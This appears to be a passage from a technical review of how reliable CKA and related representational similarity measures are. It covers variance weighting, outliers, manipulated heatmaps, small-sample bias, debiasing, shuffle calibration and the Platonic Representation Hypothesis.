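CKA averaged 0.557 over the six tests, between Procrustes at 0.580 and PWCCA at 0.544. On image networks, CKA and Procrustes performed about equally well when the layer and seed varied. Ding and colleagues could not compute PWCCA for these networks because their layers had more neurons than there were examples.

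The HANS test suggests that a good measure should not always ignore the seed. It used 100 copies of one trained BERT network, each trained further with a different seed to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies performed similarly on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on pairs designed to mislead them ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. The choice of seed therefore affected behaviour, and all three measures detected some of these differences using only ordinary sentences.

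CKA's correlation on HANS depended heavily on the layer. It was 0.658 at layer 7, slightly higher than for the other two measures, but 0.192 at layer 12, where PWCCA's was 0.574. An average over layers would not show this difference, and nor would results from the last layer alone.

None of the measures correlated well with results on the antonym and number tests, and correlations were also near zero when Ding and colleagues tested image networks on corrupted pictures. These results come from small networks, and the deletion test used a single probing task. But the deletion rule applies to any network, so we should expect the same insensitivity wherever a few components account for most of the squared eigenvalues.

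### Building artificial data that resemble neural recordings

Deletion starts from a perfect match and lowers the similarity. Cloos and colleagues instead started with a table of random numbers and repeatedly adjusted them to raise the table's similarity to a neural recording, until the score came close to 1. For a given similarity measure, this shows which features of the recording appear in the table first and which can still be missing when the score is high.

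They used recordings from five experiments in which monkeys judged moving dots, reached for targets, or viewed objects and textures. During the adjustment, they measured how well a linear regression on the artificial data could predict each principal component of the recording. They also trained a linear classifier to predict an experimental variable, such as reach direction, from the artificial data.

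The artificial data captured the largest component first and the smaller ones later. In an example with only two components, the data captured both at the same time if their variances were equal. As the second component's variance shrank, data optimised for CKA captured it only when the score was very high. Data optimised for angular Procrustes, a version of Procrustes distance rescaled to run from 0 to 1, captured it much earlier.

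We can see why from the gradient, the direction in which a small change to Y raises the score fastest. For the numerator of CKA, ‖YᵀX‖², the gradient is 2XXᵀY. This multiplies the part of Y along uᵢ by 2λᵢ, so the patterns with the largest eigenvalues grow fastest. Cloos and colleagues caution that the order may also reflect the optimisation method. When they replaced the recordings with random data that had the same variance in each component, the components appeared at almost the same scores, so the spectrum largely determined the order.

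Part of the gap between CKA and angular Procrustes comes from the arccosine used in angular scores, which stretches differences near 1. With eigenvalues of 1/i², a perfect copy of the first component alone scores 0.96 on CKA, 0.82 on angular CKA and 0.57 on angular Procrustes. The drop from 0.96 to 0.82 does not reflect greater sensitivity, because angular CKA ranks representations exactly as CKA does. The further drop to 0.57 reflects a real difference between the measures, because Procrustes weights the components differently.

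A high CKA did not guarantee that the classifier could decode the experimental variables accurately from the artificial data. In one experiment, a cue told the monkeys whether to attend to the colour or the motion of the dots, and the recording came from the frontal eye field, an area involved in eye movements. Even when the artificial data had a CKA close to 1 with this recording, the classifier identified the cue less accurately from them than from the recording. Decoding the experimental variables required several principal components, and CKA could be high before the artificial data had captured them all. Linear regression had the same problem when used without safeguards against overfitting.

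There was also no single threshold for a good score. For a recording from the prefrontal cortex during a similar task, Cloos and colleagues asked what score the artificial data needed before the classifier could recover 90% of the available information. The required score ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. Even for a single measure, angular Procrustes, it was about 0.5 for this recording and 0.8 for the one from the frontal eye field.

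Decoding accuracy is also an imperfect measure, because the classifier performed better on some artificial data sets than on the original recording. Cloos and colleagues suspected that the optimisation had removed noise, but deleting the recording's small components did not produce the same improvement.

They also tried to build data with chosen pairs of scores. For the frontal eye field recording, data with a high angular Procrustes score always had a high CKA, but data with a high CKA could have a wide range of angular Procrustes scores. A low angular Procrustes score alongside a high CKA is a reason to look at the smaller components.

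### Quadratic and linear sensitivity

Cloos and colleagues explained the difference with the earlier rule that replacing the k-th component with noise of the same variance lowers CKA to about 1 − λₖ²/Σλ² and the normalised Bures similarity to about 1 − λₖ/Σλ. The other components are unchanged, so they contribute the sum of their squared eigenvalues to the numerator of CKA. The noise adds almost nothing to the numerator because, with many examples, a random pattern hardly overlaps with any of the original components. The denominator stays at about Σλ² because the noise has the same variance as the component it replaces.

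Deleting the component instead gives the square root of the expression for CKA, because deletion also shortens Y's Gram matrix.

The normalised Bures similarity is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY divided by Σλ. These singular values are λᵢ for each unchanged component and close to 0 for the replaced one. Replacing a component therefore lowers the similarity in proportion to the component's variance, whereas it lowers CKA in proportion to the variance squared. Ding and colleagues make the same point in terms of the singular values of X, calling CKA a quartic function because λ² is the fourth power of a singular value.

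With eigenvalues of 1/i², replacing a single component has these effects.

| Component replaced | Share of variance | CKA | Normalised Bures similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 61% | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| Second | 15% | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Third | 7% | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Tenth | 0.6% | 0.9999 | 0.994 |

The first component has 100 times the variance of the tenth. Replacing the first therefore lowers normalised Bures similarity 100 times as much as replacing the tenth, and lowers CKA 10,000 times as much. Cloos and colleagues compared both formulas with the scores for all five recordings and found a close match.

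CKA is more sensitive than the normalised Bures similarity to any component whose share of the variance exceeds 1 divided by the participation ratio, and less sensitive to all others. This follows from comparing λₖ²/Σλ² with λₖ/Σλ. In the example, the participation ratio is 2.5, so the threshold is 40%, and only the first component exceeds it.

### When variance is a fair guide to importance

Weighting components by variance does no harm if the small ones are mostly noise. The evidence from the BERT probe is mixed. Deleting the smallest 55% of components lowered its accuracy by only 5 percentage points, so each of them mattered little on average. But deleting the smallest 97% reduced the probe's advantage over guessing from 30 points to 13, so together these components accounted for more than half of that advantage.

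Harvey and colleagues' link between CKA and linear readouts makes the condition more precise, because the score averages the readouts' agreement over random targets. For a single target z, the agreement between the two layers' readouts before normalisation is zᵀXXᵀYYᵀz. If Y is X with some components deleted, this equals λᵢ² when z is a remaining component uᵢ, and 0 when z is a deleted one. The average can therefore be close to 1 even when the readout for one task fails completely. Harvey and colleagues suggest that the agreement for a single target could be useful when researchers have a particular task in mind.

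A network can also rely on a feature that explains little of the variance in its activations. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to report two features of its input, an easy one that can be computed linearly and a hard one that requires a highly nonlinear function. The network learned both perfectly, even on new examples. But in the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%.

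Suppose the easy feature has its own component with 50% of the variance, and the hard feature has one with 5%. If we delete the hard feature's component, CKA with the original layer stays at 0.995 or above, however the remaining variance is distributed, but the altered layer would no longer support one of the network's two tasks.

Lampinen and colleagues illustrate the consequences with RSA, a related method from neuroscience. A network trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from those trained only on the hard one. In some cases, networks trained on the same hard features were less similar to one another than to networks trained on easy features, so networks with similar representations did not always compute similar functions.

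One cause is that networks usually learn easy features first, and features learned early take up more variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Another cause is that there may be several ways to compute a nonlinear feature, which spreads its variance over more dimensions and makes networks that perform the same task look less alike.

A feature with large variance still takes a larger disturbance to overturn, and it can influence what a network learns next. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, found that these differences in variance changed which features a network used for a later classification task. Variance may therefore be a better guide to the effects of further training than to what a network can already do.

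Variance that is irrelevant to the task can lower a similarity score if only one system has it, and raise the score if both systems share it. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* showed that strong noise in one of two otherwise identical representations lowers their CKA. A simulation in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) added fluctuations that two systems shared but that were unrelated to their decisions. These fluctuations soon dominated the RSA score, while a measure based only on the systems' decision variables still tracked the agreement relevant to the task.

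In some studies, the choice of measure changes the details more than the overall pattern. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) compared artificial networks with human brain activity during scene viewing. CKA gave higher similarity than RSA in a higher visual area, where a few components tend to dominate, and lower similarity in early visual areas, where activity has finer structure. But the CKA and RSA scores had a correlation of 0.91 across brain regions.

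Giving all dimensions equal weight, regardless of variance, would not solve the problem. In the network with two features, at most two dimensions of the last hidden layer can affect the output, so such a measure would mostly compare irrelevant ones. Lampinen and colleagues recommend studying a network's behaviour as completely as possible and intervening on its representations to see which ones cause that behaviour. They add that these experiments can miss the same features that CKA misses if researchers use principal components to choose where to intervene.

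## Moving data points without changing what the network computes

Deleting useful components from BERT hardly changed its CKA with the original model, but linear CKA can also fall almost to 0 when part of the data moves in a direction that the next layer ignores. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) proved what value the score approaches under such a move. They also trained networks whose CKA heatmaps matched almost any pattern they chose, usually with little loss of accuracy.

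### The limit and its proof

Start with a centred activation matrix X for n examples and choose a subset S of them. Let ρ be the fraction of examples in S, and let m be the mean of their activations. Now leave S in place and move all the other examples a distance c in the same direction v, a unit-length direction among the neurons. Call the result Y. As c grows,

CKA(X, Y) → ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖² / (mean of ‖x‖²) × √(participation ratio of X)

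where the mean is over the activations x of all n examples.

Davari and colleagues proved this by multiplying out the sum over all pairs of examples. The decomposition into principal components gives a shorter proof. Let t be the pattern over examples that has a 1 for each moved example and a 0 for each example in S, minus its mean. After centring, Y = X + c tvᵀ. When c is large, X is negligible next to the second term, so Y has in effect a single component, u = t/‖t‖. CKA is then the overlap of u with the whole spectrum of X:

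uᵀXXᵀu / ‖XXᵀ‖ = ‖Xᵀt‖² / (‖t‖² ‖XXᵀ‖)

The rest is substitution.

- Xᵀt is the sum of the moved examples' original activations. The columns of X sum to zero, so this is minus the sum over S, and ‖Xᵀt‖² = n²ρ²‖m‖².
- ‖t‖² = nρ(1 − ρ).
- ‖XXᵀ‖ = √Σλ², which equals Σλ divided by the square root of the participation ratio. Σλ is n times the mean of ‖x‖².

The limit does not depend on the direction v. It also does not depend on which of the two groups moves, since swapping them only changes the sign of t.

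The product of the formula's first two factors is the share of X's variance that lies between the two groups, so the limit is this share times the square root of the participation ratio. The limit is also the CKA between X and a single neuron with activation 1 for the moved examples and 0 for the others.

The score therefore need not fall. It stays at 1 if a layer consists of two tight clusters and one moves away from the other. In practice the limit should be small, because most ways of dividing the examples into two groups account for very little of the variance. For a random subset of any size, the limit averages √(participation ratio)/(n − 1). Davari and colleagues also expect a small limit, partly because weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, keeps activations small. That reason is weaker, since shrinking all activations equally leaves the ratio ‖m‖²/(mean of ‖x‖²)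 unchanged.

### One outlier among 10,000 examples

The theorem also covers a single outlier. Suppose a layer with a participation ratio of 25 processes 10,000 examples, and we move one example of typical length. The limit of CKA is (1/9,999) × 1 × 5, or about 0.0005, even though the two representations are identical on the other 9,999 examples.

The limit does not show how far the example has to move, so we did our own calculation for this layer. The following table assumes a shift in a direction in which the layer's activations do not otherwise vary, and gives distances as multiples of the typical (root mean square) length of an activation.

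| Distance moved | CKA, one example moved | CKA, random half moved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.0006 |
| 1,000 | 0.0025 | 0.0005 |

A single outlier has little effect on CKA until it is dozens of times further out than the other examples, and the distance needed grows with the square root of n. Moving half of the data affects CKA at a much shorter distance, even one typical length.

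Davari and colleagues present the outlier result as an explanation of the dominant datapoints found in wide and deep networks. Strictly, the result covers only the case in which one representation has the outlier and the other does not. If both have it, they share the same large component, and CKA rises towards 1 regardless of the other examples. The same few examples can therefore lower CKA when they are outliers in one representation and raise it when they are outliers in both.

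### Shifts that a classifier ignores

Another corollary concerns classification. Suppose a hyperplane separates S from the other examples, so that ⟨w, x⟩ ≤ k for every example in S and ⟨w, x⟩ > k for the rest. If v is orthogonal to w, then

⟨w, x + cv⟩ = ⟨w, x⟩

so every example stays on the same side of the hyperplane and at the same distance from it. The classifier gives exactly the same outputs before and after the shift, while CKA moves to its limit.

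Such a direction is easy to find in a wide layer. If this layer has 64 neurons and the next has ten, at least 54 of the 64 dimensions have no effect on the next layer.

Davari and colleagues first tested the theorem on artificial data. They drew 10,000 points from a 1,000-dimensional unit cube and another 10,000 from the same cube shifted by 1.1 along one axis. Then they moved all the points of one cube by the same distance in a random direction. As that distance grew, linear CKA between the data before and after the move soon dropped below 0.2. The limit given by the theorem is about 0.11, because only 0.4% of the variance lies between the cubes and the participation ratio is almost 1,000. By our calculation, the score reaches 0.2 at a distance of about 10, slightly more than a point's typical distance of 9 from the mean.

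CKA with an RBF kernel also dropped below 0.2, except when the bandwidth was 0.2 times the median distance between points. At that bandwidth the score did not change, but RBF CKA was less accurate at matching layers.

The second experiment used a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Davari and colleagues took the activations of 10,000 training images in the last layer before the output and fitted a linear classifier, which was about 91% accurate. They then moved the activations of one class in a direction that did not cross the classifier's boundaries. CKA between the original and modified activations quickly fell to about 0, although the same classifier was still more than 90% accurate on both. Moving a single image's activations also lowered CKA, but only at much larger distances, consistent with the table above.

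A score near 0 implies that the variance between the moved class and the rest was a small part of the total. If the ten classes had been perfectly compact and equally far apart, the limit would have been 1/3.

### Networks trained to have a chosen heatmap

In these experiments, Davari and colleagues moved the data by hand. They next asked whether a whole network could learn to have a different CKA heatmap while its outputs stayed the same. They started from a trained network and continued training it to minimise the sum of two terms:

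(difference from the original outputs) + κ × (difference from the target heatmap)

The first term is a distillation loss, which penalises differences between the new network's outputs and the original's. The second adds up ln cosh(actual CKA − target CKA) over all pairs of layers. They adjusted the weight κ at each step, multiplying it by 0.8 if accuracy on held-out images had fallen by more than a chosen tolerance and dividing it by 0.8 otherwise.

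The three targets were high CKA between the first and last layers, high CKA between all layers, and low CKA between all layers. The table shows accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images.

| Network | Original | First and last alike | All alike | All different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, linear CKA | 85.9% | 85.4% | 85.5% | 85.4% |
| Convolutional, RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.8 | 85.9% | 85.5% | 85.4% | 84.3% |
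| Convolutional, RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.4 | 85.9% | 85.7% | 85.3% | 81.7% |
| Vision Transformer | 88.7% | 88.3% | 88.5% | 85.2% |

Raising the scores reduced accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points. Lowering them had a similarly small effect for linear CKA in the convolutional network, but reduced accuracy by 3.5 points in the Vision Transformer. The altered convolutional networks also performed about as well as the original on corrupted images that they had not trained on. The original averaged 66.0% accuracy over the types of corruption, and the three altered networks averaged between 65.5% and 66.0%.

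To show how freely they could shape the heatmaps, the researchers also used drawings as targets, including a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot. The resulting heatmaps closely resembled the drawings, and the networks' accuracies were between 85.3% and 85.7%.

Davari and colleagues used the same method to make the heatmaps of wide ResNet-34 networks nearly identical to that of the standard network. Accuracy went from 93.9% to 93.3% at twice the standard width, from 93.7% to 94.1% at four times and from 93.7% to 93.2% at five times. The new heatmaps still resembled the standard one when the researchers recomputed them on tissue scans. This agrees with the earlier evidence that large networks do not need blocks of similar layers to classify well.

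The training did not specify how the networks should reach the target, but gradient descent produced the subset translation in the network with high CKA between all layers. In that network's last hidden layer, a group of images from a single class had moved far away from the others, all in roughly the same direction. If these images are also far out in the other layers, then all layers share one large component, which is enough to make every score high.

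The experiments establish that accuracy places almost no constraint on the CKA heatmap, but they may count less against CKA in ordinary use, because the altered networks were found by deliberate search. Davari and colleagues say that they do not mean to cast doubt on CKA or on the studies that used it, and that some of the transformations may not arise in many applications. They advise caution above all when the training procedure is unknown or differs between networks, as with models downloaded from the internet. The only evidence that the networks' behaviour stayed the same is their accuracy, and two networks with the same accuracy can disagree about individual images.

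CKA can also be high between networks that have learned very different things. Davari and colleagues compared three versions of a nine-layer network: one trained on CIFAR-10, one trained on the same images with random labels, and one untrained. The early layers had relatively high CKA across the three, whether or not the networks shared a seed. Yet their filters looked nothing alike, and linear probes on the first two layers showed that their features differed in how useful they were for classification.

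This may be because early layers inherit the large components of the images, such as overall brightness, whatever their filters are. Kornblith and colleagues had found trained and untrained networks to be much less alike, so the size of the effect probably depends on the network.

### Irrelevant noise, rescaled neurons and duplicates

CKA scores can also fall without any outlying examples. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) aims to train recurrent networks that solve a task in different ways, by penalising each new network for being similar to a reference network. CKA was ruled out as the similarity measure because a new network could reduce the penalty by copying the reference solution in a few dimensions and filling the rest with strong activity unrelated to the task.

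If the reference solution has k dimensions and there are P examples, strong noise lowers CKA to at most about √(k/P). The score is even lower when there are fewer noisy neurons than examples. The networks in the study had 128 neurons, and one task had P = 3,200 examples (32 trials of 100 time steps). For a reference with ten equally strong dimensions, we calculate that strong noise would lower CKA to about 0.01, even though the network contains the whole reference solution.

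The result of linear regression depends on its direction. Predicting the noisy network from the reference explains only a fraction k/P of the noisy network's variance, because the noise is unpredictable. Predicting the reference from the noisy network explains all of the reference's variance. The study therefore used regression in this second direction as the penalty, so that networks could not reduce it by adding noise. The networks trained with this penalty learned a different solution, storing information in oscillating activity instead of stable states.

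Rescaling neurons can also change the score without changing the function. In a network with ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, we can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10. The next layer receives the same input as before.

Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated neurons with equal variance. In one copy of the network we make the first neuron 10 times as large, and in another copy the second. The eigenvalues are 100 and 1 in one copy and 1 and 100 in the other, so

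CKA = (100 × 1 + 1 × 100) / (100² + 1²) = 0.02

Duplicating neurons has the same effect, and again leaves the function unchanged if their outgoing weights are reduced to compensate. *Contravariance Theory* shows that CKA between two layers can approach 0 even when the function is the same and an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) converts one layer's activations exactly into the other's. We expect weight decay to discourage the most extreme rescalings in real training, because it favours a balance between incoming and outgoing weights.

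In a related test, Davari and colleagues multiplied their artificial data by random invertible matrices. They report that CKA fell to 0 even when the mean and standard deviation of the matrix entries were both small. Because CKA ignores overall scale, the score depends on the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation rather than on the size of the entries. For data that vary about equally in 1,000 dimensions, we calculate a score of 0.71 when the mean is zero and 0.06 when it equals the standard deviation. A non-zero mean gives all the new neurons a common signal, which becomes the one dominant component.

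### What the score measures instead

These results count against using CKA to measure whether two networks compute the same thing. But CKA also has a more exact meaning. Harvey and colleagues showed that it is the average agreement between the best linear readouts from two layers. Their result assumes a penalty on each readout's squared weights, and targets whose values for different examples are uncorrelated and have equal variance. In ridge regression, which is more common, the penalty also depends on the layer's covariance, and the resulting measure is not CKA.

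Under these assumptions, the low score after a shift is correct. For any target z, the best readout from Y is proportional to YYᵀz, which for large c is close to c²(tᵀz)t. The readout therefore depends mostly on whether an example has moved, because the activations along v are so large that tiny weights can pick them up. The original classifier w still works on Y, but a new readout with a penalty on its weights would use v instead.

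The low score is an average over many tasks, so the readouts for some tasks may still agree. For example, Y separates the moved class from the rest very well, and X may too. The disagreement comes from the many other tasks in the average. Harvey and colleagues also give formulas for the tasks on which the readouts agree most and least. If K and L are the Gram matrices of X and Y, the agreement before normalisation ranges from the smallest to the largest eigenvalue of (KL + LK)/2.

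When Y has the single component u with eigenvalue 1, these two eigenvalues are (uᵀKu ± ‖Ku‖)/2. The smaller one is negative unless u is a component of X or has no overlap with X. When it is negative, the readouts from the two layers point in opposite directions for at least one task, although CKA, as an average, cannot be negative.

The least realistic assumption is that the target values for different examples are uncorrelated. It implies that two nearly identical photographs are as likely to need opposite answers as equal ones, but in real tasks, similar inputs usually have similar answers. Harvey and colleagues show how to relax this assumption by placing a third matrix, K_z, between the Gram matrices. K_z contains the expected product of the target values for each pair of examples, and the average agreement becomes proportional to tr(K K_z L). A researcher who can describe the tasks of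 interest could use this version, although its results would no longer be comparable with ordinary CKA scores.

Under the readout interpretation, a high CKA is good evidence that weight-penalised readouts from the two layers agree on average over arbitrary tasks, but weak evidence that they agree on any one task. A low CKA does not show that the networks behave differently, or that a classifier trained on one layer would fail on the other.

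*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) makes the related point that CKA, RSA and Procrustes distance were never intended to show that two systems share a mechanism or circuit. It cites model-recovery experiments by Avitan and Golan in which the model that scored highest by linear readout was often not the one that had generated the data.

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?*, compare language models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. They cite both the readout interpretation of CKA and the evidence that CKA can be manipulated, and use linear CKA only to describe the overall geometry. They compare local geometry by measuring how many nearest neighbours each text keeps. To compare function, they train a linear probe on one model, freeze it and apply it to the other.

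Reinforcement learning mostly preserved the overall geometry and the accuracy of the frozen probes, but it rearranged the local neighbourhoods in a way that CKA alone would not have detected.

A frozen probe tests whether the same classifier works on both representations, which CKA fails to detect in the corollary on separable classes. However, a rotation of the activations can ruin the probe's accuracy while leaving CKA at 1. The probe is most useful for models that share a starting point, as these did.

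### Measures that are less sensitive to outliers

Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures together, including Procrustes distance, which resists outliers better than CKA but is still affected by them. The normalised Bures similarity is closely related to Procrustes distance. When the single outlier among 10,000 examples is at 100 times the typical length, the Bures similarity is about 0.71 and CKA is 0.20. As the outlier moves further away, the Bures similarity tends to 0.01 and CKA to 0.0005.

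Scaling every example's activations to the same length before computing CKA would limit a single outlier to the influence of an ordinary example. It would not help with groups of outliers that point in the same direction, which is why dominant images can still produce blocks under a cosine kernel.

Islam and colleagues changed the kernel more thoroughly. Their measure, manifold-approximated kernel alignment (MKA), gives each example a non-zero similarity only to its k nearest neighbours, then scales these similarities so that they have the same total for every example. An outlier therefore has the same total similarity as any other example, however far away it is. Moving a whole cluster does not change MKA as long as each example keeps its neighbours.

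They tested this with two uniform clouds of points, a design based on the cubes of Davari and colleagues. RBF CKA fell as the clouds moved apart, even with a smaller bandwidth. MKA settled at a constant, higher value, as did kCKA, a simpler variant that applies the ordinary RBF kernel to nearest neighbours only. In their other tests, kCKA was more sensitive than MKA to the choice of k.

Despite this robustness, MKA is not the best measure for every kind of network. Islam and colleagues ran the six tests of the ReSi benchmark on seven vision networks, two language networks and four types of graph network. MKA had the best average rank for vision, while CKA was clearly best for language. For graphs, MKA was level with kCKA and with RBF CKA at a small bandwidth. Islam and colleagues also report that kCKA performed as well as MKA overall, and better in many cases, so most of the benefit seems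 to come from restricting the comparison to neighbours.

That restriction also discards information. If training moves one class far from the others, a later layer can read out that class much more easily, but a measure based only on neighbours would give the two layers a perfect similarity score.

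## Scores computed from too few examples or neurons

Two layers that have nothing in common can have a linear CKA of 0.80 if they are wide and we compare them on too few examples. Suppose X and Y each have p neurons and n examples, and all their activations are independent random numbers from the same normal distribution. Their score is then about

CKA ≈ p/(p + n)

| Neurons per layer | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples | 100,000 examples |
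|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 512 | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.04 |

Recording too few neurons, by contrast, lowers the score. This is mainly a problem in neuroscience, because we can usually read every neuron in an artificial network but only a small sample of those in a brain.

### Why unrelated layers score above zero

The formula follows from the sizes of the entries in YᵀX and XᵀX. Each of the p² entries of YᵀX is a sum of n products that average 0, so its square averages about n, and the numerator of CKA is about p²n. In XᵀX, the p diagonal entries are each about n and contribute pn² to the sum of squares. The other entries contribute about p²n. The denominator is therefore about pn(n + p), so CKA is about p/(p + n). Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, prove the result for the numerator and call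 the effect the width confounder.

The decomposition into principal components also explains why unrelated layers can score high. With few examples, wide random layers have nearly flat spectra, so hundreds of components carry substantial weight. If there are more neurons than examples, the components of each layer also span the whole space of centred patterns, which has n − 1 dimensions. The squared cosine between two unrelated components averages only 1/(n − 1), or 1/999 for 1,000 examples. But with 4,096 neurons per layer, the participation ratio of each layer is about 803, so the weights on the squared cosines also add up to about 803, and the CKA score is about 803/999, or 0.80.

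We can extend this to any two layers by shuffling the rows of Y, which pairs each example in X with a random example in Y. Averaged over all possible orders, the score is exactly

√(participation ratio of X × participation ratio of Y) / (n − 1)

This holds because averaging the shuffled Gram matrices leaves a multiple of the centring matrix H, and shuffling does not change either spectrum. The number of neurons therefore affects this bias only through the participation ratio, and the bias is smaller when a few components dominate. If two layers have 4,096 neurons each but participation ratios of 25, their average shuffled score on 1,000 examples is 0.025, not 0.80.

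The bias also affects layers that do share something. Gröger and colleagues consider random layers in which each neuron of X has a correlation of ρ with one neuron of Y and is unrelated to the others. With unlimited examples, CKA would be ρ². They prove that the measured score instead tends to 1 as the layers get wider, if the number of examples stays fixed. For intermediate widths, we calculate a score of about

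(p + ρ²n)/(p + n)

With 4,096 neurons and 1,000 examples, linear CKA gives a score of 0.85 when the true similarity is 0.25. Scores range only from 0.80 for unrelated layers to 1 for identical ones.

### Zeroing the diagonals

Most of the bias comes from comparing each example with itself. The diagonal entries of a Gram matrix are the squared lengths of the activations, which are positive in both layers whether or not the layers are related. For random layers with 4,096 neurons, a diagonal entry is about 4,096, while an entry for two different examples is typically about 64 in magnitude and equally likely to be positive or negative. With 1,000 examples, the diagonal accounts for about 80% of the sum of squared entries, and the CKA score is also about 0.8.

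Song and colleagues derived an unbiased estimator of HSIC in 2012 that leaves out these entries. Let K̃ and L̃ be the Gram matrices XXᵀ and YYᵀ with their diagonals set to zero, and let 1 be a column of n ones. The estimator is

HSIC₁(K, L) = [tr(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2(1ᵀK̃L̃1)/(n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

The first term multiplies the two layers' similarities for each pair of different examples and adds up the products. The other terms replace the usual centring, which would mix the diagonal entries back in. They use the sum of all entries in each matrix (1ᵀK̃1 and 1ᵀL̃1) and the dot product of the two lists of row sums (1ᵀK̃L̃1). The formula requires at least four examples.

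Debiased CKA uses HSIC₁ in the numerator and in both factors of the denominator. The score averages exactly 0 over all shuffles, so some shuffles must give negative scores.

The four pictures of cats and dogs give an extreme example. Let one layer have a single neuron for species and the other a single neuron for colour, each with activations of +1 and −1. For these two layers, tr(K̃L̃) is −4, the entries of each matrix add up to −4, and the dot product of the row sums is 4. Hence

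HSIC₁(K, L) = (−4 + 16/6 − 4)/4 = −1.33

Comparing either layer with itself gives 2.67, so debiased CKA is −0.5, while ordinary CKA is 0.

The negative score means that the layers are less similar than random pairing would make them on average, not that they are opposites. If we shuffle the colour neuron's values over the four pictures, a third of the orders match species perfectly, apart from a possible change of sign, and score 1 on both versions of CKA. The other two thirds have no correlation with species. Ordinary CKA scores these 0 and averages 1/3 over all orders, whereas debiased CKA scores them −0.5 and averages 0. Negative scores are usually close to 0 when there are many examples. Replacing them with 0 before averaging would bring back some of the upward bias.

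Debiased CKA is still not strictly unbiased when the layers are related, because a ratio of HSIC estimates need not be correct on average even when each of the three estimates is.

### Computing CKA in small batches

Debiasing also makes it possible to compute CKA without holding a whole data set's activations in memory. Nguyen and colleagues did this in their 2020 study of wide and deep networks. They split the test images into minibatches of 256, computed the three HSIC terms for each batch i, and averaged each term over the batches before dividing:

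CKA = mean of HSIC₁(Kᵢ, Lᵢ) / √(mean of HSIC₁(Kᵢ, Kᵢ) × mean of HSIC₁(Lᵢ, Lᵢ))

They went through the test set ten times, using each image at most once per pass. They prove that the result converges to the value computed on the whole data set as a single batch.

Computing CKA in batches solves the memory problem, and the unbiased estimator makes the result independent of the batch size. Using batches with the ordinary estimator would make the bias worse. For example, two unrelated random layers with 4,096 neurons each would score 0.94 on batches of 256 images, however many batches we averaged.

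The method uses less memory but is somewhat less precise, because it compares only images in the same batch. With 10,000 test images, ten passes cover at most about a quarter of all pairs. If a few images have very large activations, the result may also depend on which images share a batch with them.

Nguyen and colleagues used this estimator for their heatmaps, so small-sample bias does not explain the blocks of similar layers they found.

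### Comparing a score with shuffled data

Gröger and colleagues correct the bias by shuffling the examples, which works for any similarity measure. Their procedure has four steps.

1. Compute the score for the correctly paired examples.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y and compute the score again, at least 200 times.
3. Put the correct score and the shuffled scores in order, and take the value 95% of the way up the list as a threshold τ.
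4. Report (score − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if this is negative.

A perfect score stays at 1, and any score at or below the threshold becomes 0. In the example with a true similarity of 0.25, the raw score is 0.853, the shuffled scores are all close to 0.80, and the threshold is 0.804. The calibrated score is then (0.853 − 0.804)/(1 − 0.804) = 0.25. It matches the true similarity this well because the random layers have equal widths and flat spectra, and we should not expect such a close match for every pair of layers.

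Gröger and colleagues tested unrelated random data, varying the number of examples from 128 to 4,096 and the width from 128 to 2,048. Raw CKA rose with the ratio of width to examples, while calibrated CKA stayed at 0, including when the data had more extreme values than a normal distribution produces. At most about 5% of unrelated pairs exceeded the threshold, as intended. Calibrated CKA also closely matched an existing debiased version. On an older graphics card, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers, because shuffling only reorders the rows and columns of a Gram matrix.

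Shuffling can also correct a bias that remains in debiased CKA. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report only the highest score. The more layers the networks have, the higher this maximum will be by chance. In a simulation with unrelated random layers, the maximum was higher for networks with 128 layers than for networks with two. Calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum did not remove this bias. To correct it, we have to apply the same shuffle to all layers of one network, take the maximum score for each shuffle, and calibrate the real maximum against these shuffled maxima.

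The method assumes that any pairing of examples would be equally likely if the layers were unrelated. This assumption fails for grouped data, such as several frames from the same video. For such data, we can shuffle only in ways that preserve the groups.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Using calibrated instead of raw scores changes the evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to the hypothesis, neural networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they grow, even if some learn from images and others from text. The evidence included the finding that more capable language networks were more similar to vision networks. But larger networks are usually wider and deeper, and both width and depth raise the highest score found by chance.

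Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,024 images and their captions. They used language networks from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families and vision networks from five families, which gave 204 pairs. For each pair, they took the highest score over all combinations of layers. The ratio of layer width to number of examples ranged from 0.19 to 8. For unrelated random layers with flat spectra, increasing the ratio from 0.19 to 8 would by itself raise CKA from 0.16 to 0.89.

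They then correlated the scores with the language networks' ranking by capability, before and after calibration.

| Measure | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| RBF CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
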